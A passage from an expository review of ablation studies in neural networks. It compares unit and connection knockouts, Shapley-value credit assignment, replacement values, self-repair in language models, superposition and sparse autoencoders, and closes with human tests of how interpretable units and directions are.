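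Zhou and colleagues ran this test on conv5 of AlexNet and on the last group of layers in the 18-layer ResNet. In both networks, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but only very slightly.

Comparing the removal of units with the removal of random directions is a much better test of whether units are special than comparing units with connections. Node knockout can do more harm than synapse knockout because each unit pools many inputs, or because every unit in the next layer loses the same input at once. Neither explanation applies to units and random directions, since removing either takes one dimension from the same layer and leaves the weights alone. The amounts removed also match on average. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations (3² + 1² = 10 and 2.6² + 1.8² = 10), so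 the average squared activation per direction equals the average per unit. If features were spread over units in random combinations, removing units and removing random directions should do about equal harm, so the rotation test could have shown that units are not special.

Removing a random direction can leave negative activations, like the −1.08 above, which a rectified unit never produces. The next layer was never trained on such values, so they should exaggerate the damage from removing random directions. Removing single units still did more damage to the worst-hit class, so this flaw in the comparison probably makes the result more convincing.

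The test shows that class information lines up better with units than with random directions, but it leaves open whether units are the best directions to look at. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a harder comparison, which involves removing combinations of units that are selective for a particular feature, such as curves. If removing the combinations does more harm than removing the most selective single units, the network relies more on the combinations. Other methods of finding directions make this comparison possible.

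### How training changes the role of single units

Some common training techniques spread class information across more units. One of these, batch normalisation, rescales each unit's inputs to a standard average and spread over each batch of training images. Morcos and colleagues found that it made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to removing units and lowered the units' class selectivity. When Zhou and colleagues added it to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but in every layer, removing one unit did less damage to the worst-hit class.

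Dropout had a stronger effect, but only in the layer where it was applied. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with 50% dropout on conv5, the largest drops in class accuracy in that layer became much smaller, and far fewer of its units matched a recognisable concept. In conv4, however, the largest drops grew, as if some specialised units had moved down a layer. The network was also 2% less accurate.

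Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout in training by making just enough copies of the information it uses. They trained networks to classify digits with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. Each network kept nearly all its training accuracy until the share of units removed reached its dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels than in the others. Dropout can therefore hide a network's dependence on its units until more are removed than were dropped in training.

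Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned with that unit present. The other units adapted to it, so the damage is weak evidence of how well the network would work if it had never developed selective units. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that redundancy can hide how much a property matters.

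So Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. Networks learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong their answers are. They added a term for selectivity:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

Training penalises selectivity when α is negative, rewards it when α is positive, and is normal when α is 0. The α term excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to name a class.

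An 18-layer ResNet trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity during training with α = −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was no different from normal training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and to about 25% at α = 5. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of twenty, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

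The CIFAR-10 result is evidence about features as well as classes. A unit that responded only to wheels would be more active for trucks than for cats, so its class selectivity would be well above zero. If selectivity is near zero across the network, hardly any of its units can be such dedicated detectors. A network can therefore classify images almost as well without them, but this doesn't tell us whether a normally trained AlexNet has them.

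The penalty applies only to single units, so the network could have moved its class selectivity into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination with the highest class selectivity and found that the penalty lowered that maximum too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so class information that no longer showed in single units may have survived in combinations of them.

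Later work on a larger network complicates the claim that selective units are unnecessary. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a 50-layer ResNet as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the training images, then fell in the early and middle layers. Penalising selectivity from the start significantly lowered accuracy, but penalising it only from the fifth pass made little difference. Selective units may help a network to learn even if it can largely do without them afterwards, though Ranadive and colleagues don't know how they help.

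In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units first did less damage at every stage of training than removing units in random order, but in the last group of layers it did more. This difference between layers partly reconciles the two papers from 2018. Morcos and colleagues found most of their negative correlation in early layers, while the most striking examples from Zhou and colleagues, including the bed unit, come from layers near the output.

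### Vision transformers and other recent work

The 2018 experiments used convolutional networks on images and dense networks on digits, and mostly tested single units. Since then, researchers have also studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from different patches. Transformers have dense layers between these steps, and units in those layers can still be removed. Recent studies more often remove a chosen group of units and compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size.

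*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes a method for finding sets of linked units that together represent a visual concept. Removing these sets from transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) selects units across layers for their joint effect on the answer. Removing these units, or doubling their activations, changed accuracy more than doing the same to units chosen by other methods. Both results show that a transformer depends on some units much more than on others, but because the methods look for important groups, neither result shows that one unit carries a concept alone.

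*ReMem* (2025) reports that some units in the upper dense layers of a transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet are highly predictive of the class label. It suggests that these units act as experts, alone or in small groups, and specialise largely by class. This fits the older finding that units near the output are the most class-specific, though the evidence consists mainly of pictures of the most critical units.

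Units become less specific when more classes share them. *UnAct* (2026) makes an image classifier forget a chosen class by damping the units that respond most to it, without changing any weights. The last group of layers in its networks has 512 output units. The chosen units captured a larger share of the forgotten class's activation than of the other classes' activation, but the ratio between the two shares fell from 4.38 to 3.19 to 2.54 as the number of classes grew. Even units picked for one class therefore responded considerably to the others.

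The effect also depends heavily on which units are removed. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks units by how strongly they are tied to one region of one photograph, the tail of a Birman cat. With 70% of the units removed, the network's average probability for the correct breed was 0.61 when the top-ranked units went first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the lowest-ranked went first. The ranking clearly picked out units that mattered for the breed. But the network still favoured the correct breed without most of them, whereas Bau and colleagues brought accuracy on one class close to chance by removing 20 of 512 units. They had chosen units by how much removing them damaged the class, which is a more direct way to find the ones it depends on.

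Removing connections can also damage particular classes. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruning in small intrusion-detection networks, reviews earlier work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy while most of the loss was in a few classes and unusual images. Pruning is no substitute for synapse knockout, but this finding limits what concentrated damage after the removal of a unit can show. Such damage shows that some classes depend on that unit more than others do, but a comparison like the rotation test is needed to show that it has anything to do with units in particular.

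## How redundancy, interaction and the replacement value distort the measured damage

The damage from removing a unit depends partly on what the rest of the network can do without it. Suppose a classifier has two units that detect wheels and can recognise a bus with either one. Removing one leaves accuracy unchanged, so single removals suggest that neither unit matters, even though the network fails when both are removed. If the network instead needs both a wheel detector and a window detector to recognise a bus, removing either one eliminates all its accuracy on buses, so the two measured losses add up to twice its original accuracy on buses.

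### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, fixes this accounting problem. Start with every unit in a layer switched off, switch them on one at a time in random order, and note how much performance rises with each. A unit's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

Here n is the number of units, R runs over the n! orders of the units, Sᵢ(R) is the set of units before unit i in R, and v(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working.

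If two wheel detectors are interchangeable, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If the network needs both a wheel detector and a window detector, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each again has a Shapley value of ½.

| What the network needs | Loss from removing one unit | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
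|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Both units | 1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Neither in particular: each adds half the accuracy | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The interaction is what the two units achieve together minus the sum of what each achieves alone. The table includes it because the Shapley value is the same in every row and so doesn't distinguish copies from partners. Removing one unit from an intact network does distinguish the rows, but it measures only what that unit adds when every other unit is already present.

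Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact network and one with all its parts removed, and a part that never changes the result gets zero. *TopoSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to both the inputs and the architecture of a network, relies on both properties. It also notes that an exact calculation requires testing every possible combination of parts. For the 96 filters of AlexNet's first layer, that means about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders in which parts can be removed.

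### A neuron whose removal did no harm

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the effects of single removals with Shapley values in a network small enough to test thoroughly, with 19 neurons and 51 connections. An evolutionary algorithm had shaped the network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They removed each neuron and each connection in turn, had the network play thousands of games after each removal, and then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

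Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more harm than any other single removal. The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and the network performs whichever action has the most active output. One input strongly excites neuron 0, and the loop inhibits it. In a simplified version, the input adds 0.9, the loop subtracts 0.7, and the best of the other actions scores 0.6. The intact network plays normally because "no action" scores only 0.2. Without the loop, "no action" scores 0.9, and the player stands still until a laser hits it. Removing the whole neuron, or only its input, prevents "no action" from scoring highest, so the network keeps playing.

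Removing the input as well as the loop therefore restored the score. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, first seen in cats, in which a second injury reverses the harm done by the first.

Removing one of a unit's connections can do more harm than removing the whole unit, as neuron 0 shows. A silent unit deprives the network of information, but a damaged unit that stays active can also send false signals. Only synapse knockout can cause false activity within the damaged layer, yet in AlexNet it did less harm than node knockout. If some of that harm came from false signals, the part due to lost information was even smaller.

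Fakhar and Hilgetag's explanation fits the loop better than it fits neuron 0. When neuron 0 is absent, there is no excess activity, so the neuron can't contribute by preventing it. Its high rank must come from combinations in which other neurons were also missing, and their explanation doesn't cover what neuron 0 does in those.

A game-playing network with a feedback loop also differs greatly from an image classifier. Neuron 0's excess activity can persist from one moment to the next, and each bad move changes the network's later inputs. AlexNet processes each image once and has no loops. In AlexNet, a negative weight from another unit can suppress a unit in much the same way, but a filter in conv_3 has 2,304 weights, so it would rarely depend so heavily on one of them. The Space Invaders result disproves a general rule about units and connections, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails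 in AlexNet.

### Pairs of units, and what retraining recovers

The digit classifier in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* has no loops, but its units also interact strongly. Its first hidden layer has only 20 units, and the intact network classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 44.5 percentage points. The most damaging removal lowered accuracy by over 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9.

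The pairs of units mentioned earlier, which did more harm when removed together than separately, suggest redundancy. In one pair, the network still classified more than half of the 6s correctly after losing either unit, but not after losing both. The study reports the overall loss in accuracy for five single removals: 44.5, 25.4, 14.6, 11.6 and 1.4 points, which add up to 97.5. Removing every unit would reduce accuracy to about 10%, so the network had only about 85 points to lose. On balance, the units in this layer therefore depended on one another more than they duplicated one another, unless removing some of the other 15 raised accuracy considerably.

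Removing two units together can do more harm than the separate removals combined, even if the units store different features. Suppose a network scores "bus" 10 points above the next class, and its wheel and window detectors each add 6 points to that lead. Removing either detector leaves a lead of 4, so the network still gets the bus right. Removing both puts "bus" 2 points behind, so the network gets it wrong. This is the "either unit" row of the table, since either detector is enough for the correct answer even though they detect different things.

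Removing a unit that is useful to the network overall can still improve accuracy on one class. Removing one such unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. These gains can combine. Two other units raised accuracy on 5s by 3.14 and 0.45 points when removed separately, and by 5.16 points when removed together.

The same study removed a quarter of the filters from either of two layers of VGG-19 and then retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was within 1 point of its original value. The network still recovered to within 4 points when repeated rounds of damage, each followed by retraining, had removed about 80% of a layer's filters.

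This shows that the remaining filters had enough capacity for the task and that the layers below still supplied enough information. As with the network that Moore and colleagues retrained, it can't show what the surviving filters carried before retraining, because they could have learned a lot from a single pass through 1.2 million labelled images. A stricter test would freeze the damaged layer and everything below it, and retrain only the layers above. If accuracy then returned, the surviving filters must already have held the information, in a form that the old weights above them didn't use. Poor recovery would be harder to interpret, because the layers above may not have learned to use information that was there.

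### What to put in the place of a removed unit

Cheney and colleagues made a removed unit output zero for every image. Any other constant would remove just as much information about the image, but the measured damage can be very different. Researchers commonly choose one of four replacements:

- **Zero.** The unit outputs 0 whatever the input.
- **Mean.** It outputs its average value over many inputs.
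- **Resampled.** It outputs the value it had on another input, drawn at random.
- **Optimal.** It outputs the constant that does the least harm on average, which researchers find by a search much like ordinary training.

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

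Suppose a unit outputs 9 on images without fur and 11 on images with fur. A unit in the next layer receives this value with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −8, so together they contribute 1 or 3 to its total input. Fixing the first unit at its mean of 10 removes the information about fur but leaves the next unit working. Fixing it at zero removes the same information but also lowers the contribution to −8, so the next unit stays silent unless its other inputs add up to more than 8. Most of the damage may then come from silencing the second unit, although all of it is attributed to the first.

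Zero can also be the better replacement value. A unit that outputs 20 on the 5% of images with beds and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1. Replacing its output with the mean would give the next layer a faint bed signal on every image, a signal that layer may never have received in training. A resampled value would usually be 0, but one time in twenty it would add a full-strength bed signal to a picture of, say, a waterfall.

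Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that fixing the units at their mean activation did significantly more harm than setting them to zero. You'd expect this if most of those units were silent on most images, like the bed detector. It is also further evidence that node knockout doesn't cause harm mainly by weakening signals, since using the mean keeps the next layer's average input unchanged.

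Zero is a poor replacement value in language models. Li and Janson removed parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median part, the optimal constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. All four replacements remove the same information, so about nine tenths of the damage under zero was spoofing. Zero may be a less natural resting value for these parts than for a rectified unit because their outputs can be positive or negative.

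The optimal constant can't do more damage than the other three. A resampled value is a random draw from many constants, so its average damage is the average of theirs, which can't be lower than the damage of the best one. But which constant is optimal depends on the test images. If a researcher removes the bed unit and tests the network only on bedrooms, the best constant may be the one for "bed present". The replacement then helps the network get the bedrooms right, and the unit appears to do nothing. To measure damage to one class, the researcher should therefore choose the constant using images of all classes.

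Recent studies of language models also check the effect of the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with the mean. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that the choice matters far more when nearly everything is replaced. When the study kept only the parts it had identified as important for a prediction, the prediction survived in 33% of cases if the rest were set to zero and in 3% if they were given resampled values. When it replaced only the important parts, the choice changed the result by just seven percentage points. This suggests that, in the AlexNet curves, the choice of zero affects the points for 50% or more of a layer more than the points for 10%.

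Deleting a weight can change a unit's average input even when the average weight in the matrix is close to zero. A connection contributes its weight times its input, and rectified inputs are never negative, so deleting a weight of 0.02 with an average input of 10 removes 0.2 on average. Replacing the weight with the matrix average instead of zero makes little difference if that average is itself near zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared the two replacements in a small language model, where the average was very close to zero, and the typical damage differed by only about 2%. The same should hold in AlexNet's conv_3, where positive and negative weights nearly balance.

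The two knockouts could be compared more evenly by replacing every lost contribution c with its own average over images, c̄. If each contribution survives independently with probability q, the damaged sum has

mean = Σ c̄ᵢ + q Σ (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)

variance = q(1 − q) Σ (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)²

This is the earlier variance formula with each contribution measured from its average, so only the part that varies from image to image causes damage. For a connection, it amounts to adding the lost average to the unit's bias. Running both knockouts this way would show how much of the gap in AlexNet comes from lost information and how much from shifting the next layer's inputs. (Since the mean can itself do harm, as it did on CIFAR-10, the results would be best read alongside the original ones.)

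### Later parts that compensate

A network can also respond to damage without any retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer, including the attention layers that move information between words, adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible next word. This allowed them to measure a layer's importance both by converting its output alone into a score for the predicted word and by replacing that output with values from other prompts and measuring how much the score fell.

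For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first, even though you'd expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also disrupts the layers that use it. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one factual prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Some of the later dense layers, which normally lower the predicted word's score, lowered it less. No weights had changed, and the model had been trained without dropout, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

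A toy example shows how fixed weights can do this. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, b − a), where a is the activity of the main unit and b comes from a second source of the same information. If both are 5, the later unit outputs 0. If the main unit is removed, the later unit outputs 5, which replaces the lost activity. Recording the intact network would suggest that the later unit does nothing, and removing the main unit would suggest the same about the main unit. Rectified image networks can contain units arranged this way, and inhibition between neurons had much the same effect in the spiking network described earlier.

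The compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, over a million words and word pieces. It found some compensation for many heads, including heads in the last layer. Backup parts in later layers can't explain the last-layer cases, because there are no later layers. The model's final rescaling step might explain them, since it changes the relative size of whatever remains.

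### Systems whose parts have known jobs

These problems are easier to see in a system that people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) simulated the chip from an early video game console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game.

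Calling one of these a Donkey Kong transistor would be the kind of conclusion that Jonas and Kording describe as "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions such as adding two numbers, and one game may happen to need a function that the others don't. Likewise, if removing a unit damages one class of image, that doesn't show what the unit detects. The unit may detect something quite general that only that class, among those tested, depends on.

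Each transistor in the microprocessor does have a specific job, but the games were the wrong functions to look for. The example is therefore not an argument against localised functions. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one calculation. The equivalent for an image network would be to test simple features, such as edges or textures, separately.

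In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) trained ten tiny networks, each to recognise one digit with two hidden units. They joined these into one network with 20 hidden units, so they knew which digit each unit helped recognise. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of the same size on all ten digits. They estimated how much information about each digit passed through sets of units, then removed those sets.

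Their units output values from −1 to 1, and they considered several values to replace a knocked-out unit's output. A random value would keep sending noise through the network. A constant 1 would make a unit that always outputs 1 look useless, while a constant −1 might make the same unit look essential. They chose zero as the closest to removing the unit, but acknowledged that it can also have unwanted effects.

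The amount of information passing through a set of units explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the assembled network, and at least 45% in the ordinary one. Damage was therefore a better guide to information in the assembled network, where the code was localised by design. Even there, one unit carried information about the digit 1 but wasn't essential for recognising it. In the ordinary network, many units carried information that the network could do without, which Hintze and Adami attribute to redundancy.

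### Removing many parts in combination

One remedy for misleading single removals is to remove units in many combinations. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used such combinations to estimate each unit's Shapley value, its average contribution to performance, in digit classifiers with 200 hidden units. Some networks were trained normally and others with regularisation, which penalises large weights. Removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced the regularised networks to chance but left the normal ones at 50% accuracy. Removing the other 160 did not harm the regularised networks and only slightly harmed the normal ones. Regularisation had made the networks depend on a few units, but many of these units contributed to recognising several digits, so each digit did not have its own.

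Dixit and colleagues also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight large sub-networks called experts. One expert near the bottom of the network mattered for every task they tried. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in its layer made no significant difference. They then ranked all 256 experts by their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on school maths problems, where it normally scored about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly, but removing the 70 lowest-ranked reduced it by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert.

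Shapley values can also identify contributions that don't show up in recordings of activity. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, trained a network to continue an irregular time series. One unit's activity barely fluctuated, but the unit contributed a great deal to the output because later operations strongly transformed its activity. A quiet unit in an image network could be important for the same reason.

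A Shapley analysis of AlexNet would be less decisive than it sounds, because the values for conv_1 would depend almost entirely on what a filter adds when more than half of the layer is already working. The values for the layer's 96 filters would add up to 0.791 − 0.005 = 0.786, or about 0.008 per filter. Cheney and colleagues found accuracy below 0.04 with half the filters gone. So if you switched the filters on in random order, the first 48 would raise accuracy by less than 0.035, and the last 48 would add the remaining 0.75 or so.

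You could also calculate Shapley values for conv_1's 34,848 weights. They would add up to the same 0.786, because removing all the weights also leaves the network at chance. The average filter would therefore get as much credit as 363 average weights, the number it contains, whether the layer stored its features in single units or spread them over all 96. Since the filters and their weights have the same total credit, the gap between node knockout and synapse knockout comes from interactions, because what a filter or a weight adds depends on which others are still working.

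## Features that match neither single units nor single connections

Node knockout silences one unit and synapse knockout deletes one connection, but training doesn't guarantee that each feature corresponds to a single unit or connection. If a feature is spread across many units, either knockout removes part of it along with parts of other features.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images constructed to activate the unit strongly contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it is not responding to some subtle visual property they share. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

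A unit can serve many classes without being polysemantic. A unit for snow helps a network recognize both ski resorts and igloos, but it still responds to only one property. An object can also be spread over several units while each of its features has its own unit, as when a red square activates one unit for red and another for squares. Polysemantic units are a bigger problem for the idea that units represent features, because no single property describes what they respond to.

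InceptionV1 also shows one way such units can arise. One layer has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, and has no equally pure car unit. The earlier layer had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty in telling them apart doesn't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can determine which of the two is present.

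In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by using directions that overlap slightly. A layer of n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if n is large, it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in small networks where they chose the features themselves. The network had to squeeze a list of feature values x into a smaller layer and then recover it:

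h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which layer h represents one feature. With five features and two units, a network trained on features that were nearly always present represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was present only 5% of the time and all were equally important, the network represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

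### Three features in two units

For three equally important and equally rare features in two units, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The directions can be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If only feature 2 is present, with a value of 1, the units output −½ and √3/2. To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's output by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the results. Feature 2 gives ¼ + ¾ = 1. Features 1 and 3 both give −½, which the rectifier turns into 0. The next layer therefore recovers the values of all three features exactly, although there are only two units.

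The features interfere with each other when more than one is present. With features 1 and 2 both on, the units output ½ and √3/2, and the readout for each feature falls to ½. With all three on, the features cancel and both units output zero. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, only about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or more. If each is present half the time, that share rises to 57%. Superposition therefore suits rare features.

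Now silence one unit and present each feature on its own:

| | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 | Readout of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 silenced | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |
| Unit 2 silenced | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

Suppose the network's answer is the feature with the highest readout, with ties broken at random. With unit 1 silenced, the network still gets features 2 and 3 right every time, because the correct readout, ¾, is well above the others. On feature 1 all three readouts tie, so accuracy falls from 100% to 33%. Losing a unit dedicated to feature 1 would produce the same accuracies.

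Feature 1 depends on unit 1 alone, but unit 1 also carries part of the other two features. Silencing a unit reduces each feature's readout by the square of that feature's weight on the unit, so silencing unit 1 causes losses of 1, ¼ and ¼. The two smaller losses don't show up in accuracy because the network has some margin to spare. Silencing unit 2 causes losses of 0, ¾ and ¾. Both sets add up to 1.5, so the two units carry the same total amount, even though unit 1 looks specialised and unit 2 looks shared.

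Silencing unit 2 also makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, which the table doesn't show. Either feature now makes unit 1 output −½, so the readouts of both features are ¼ whichever one is present.

The apparent specialisation of unit 1 depends on the triangle's orientation. Elhage and colleagues point out that you can rotate this network's hidden layer without changing its behaviour, as long as you rotate all the weights with it. If you turn the triangle by 30 degrees, the intact network gives the same answers as before, but the two units swap roles. Silencing unit 2 now leaves readouts of ¾, ¾ and 0, so unit 2 looks dedicated to feature 3. Silencing unit 1 leaves ¼, ¼ and 1, and the network can no longer tell features 1 and 2 apart, so unit 1, which looked dedicated to feature 1, now looks shared.

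Knockouts can also miss a variable completely when it doesn't match any single unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network in which interventions on single hidden units failed to find the two input values the network was supposed to represent. After a change of axes, the first two hidden dimensions equalled the two inputs. The paper calls the earlier negative conclusion spurious because the original choice of axes was arbitrary.

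AlexNet's axes are less arbitrary than those in the triangle example because its hidden units are rectified. A rectified unit can't output negative numbers, and the rectifier acts on each unit separately. When Elhage and colleagues added a rectifier to the hidden layer, features began to line up with units. In a version with ten features and five units, many units had one feature each when the features were common. As the features became rarer, more of the units became polysemantic, and both kinds of unit could exist in the same network. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, so their result doesn't show what fraction of AlexNet's filters are shared between features.

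### Finding the directions

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for them in the recorded activations of a layer. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives a standard version:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d))

ĥ = W_d z − b_h

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the layer's activity, and z is a much longer list of feature values. The second line reconstructs the activity from z, using one direction (a column of W_d) per feature. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero on any given image.

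On the triangle, an autoencoder with three features and no biases can do this perfectly. Given the activity (−½, √3/2), it computes −½, 1 and −½, rectifies these to 0, 1 and 0, and rebuilds the activity as 1 × d₂. A researcher can then remove feature 1 by subtracting its value times d₁ from the layer. When feature 1 is present alone, its readout falls to 0. When feature 2 or 3 is present alone, feature 1's value is 0, so the subtraction changes nothing and the present feature's readout stays at 1. Silencing unit 1 also eliminated feature 1, but it reduced the readout of each of the other two features by a quarter.

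The penalty shrinks weak features along with useless ones, so *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) builds on a different type of autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest feature values for each input. To check whether a learned feature has a single meaning, the paper scores the similarity of the images that activate it most strongly.

Similarity among the images that most strongly activate a feature is weak evidence that the network uses it. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activity, some of which may not affect the network's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites Stevens and colleagues for the view that interpreting a feature requires controlled interventions on it as well as looking at its top images.

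A direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, can predict something well without identifying the units that the network uses for it. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used the activations of AlexNet's first dense layer to predict activity in a region of the human brain that responds to faces. They fitted two weighted combinations of the same units, one of them restricted to few units and positive weights. The two predicted new data about equally well. They then silenced the 1% of units with the largest weights in each combination, about 41 of 4,096, and measured the loss of accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes. The two patterns of loss had a correlation of only 0.149. One set of units mattered for classes whose photographs often include faces, such as trombones, while the other mattered for classes such as container ships and poles.

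### Do people find directions easier to understand than units?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this on 481 people. They chose 80 units in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, and paired each unit with a learned direction from the same layer.

To find the direction, they recorded the whole layer's activity on the 300 images that activated the unit most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to express the activity on each image as a sum of positive multiples of ten shared patterns, and picked the pattern that was most often the strongest. They preferred this to a sparse autoencoder because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative weights, which a rectified layer can never fully produce.

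In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would score 50%. In the first experiment, people could sometimes solve a trial by noticing that, for example, only the second group showed monkeys. The other two experiments therefore drew both groups from similar classes.

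| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar classes in both groups | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar classes in both groups | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The directions did better each time, and accuracy for them rose with the depth of the layer. Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the network's answer was to each unit and each direction. The directions mattered about as much as the units in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG-16, so they weren't easier to understand merely because they didn't affect the answer.

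The advantage is only four to nine percentage points, and units still scored well above 50%, though 50% is too low a baseline. For *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reran the original task, replacing only the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. People still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the wrong answer. Ruling out wrong answers probably also accounts for some of the 78.8% for single units in the first experiment.

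The 2026 study avoids the problem by having people click on the part of a new image where they think the feature appears. It used sparse autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer has units, on six vision transformers, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where chance is 50, the features of a transformer trained on class labels scored 86. Those of DINOv2, a model of similar size trained without labels, scored 71, although people were more confident describing its features than any other model's. The results show that an autoencoder doesn't make every network equally easy to read, but they can't show that directions are better than units in transformers, because the study didn't test single units.

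### How closely features line up with units

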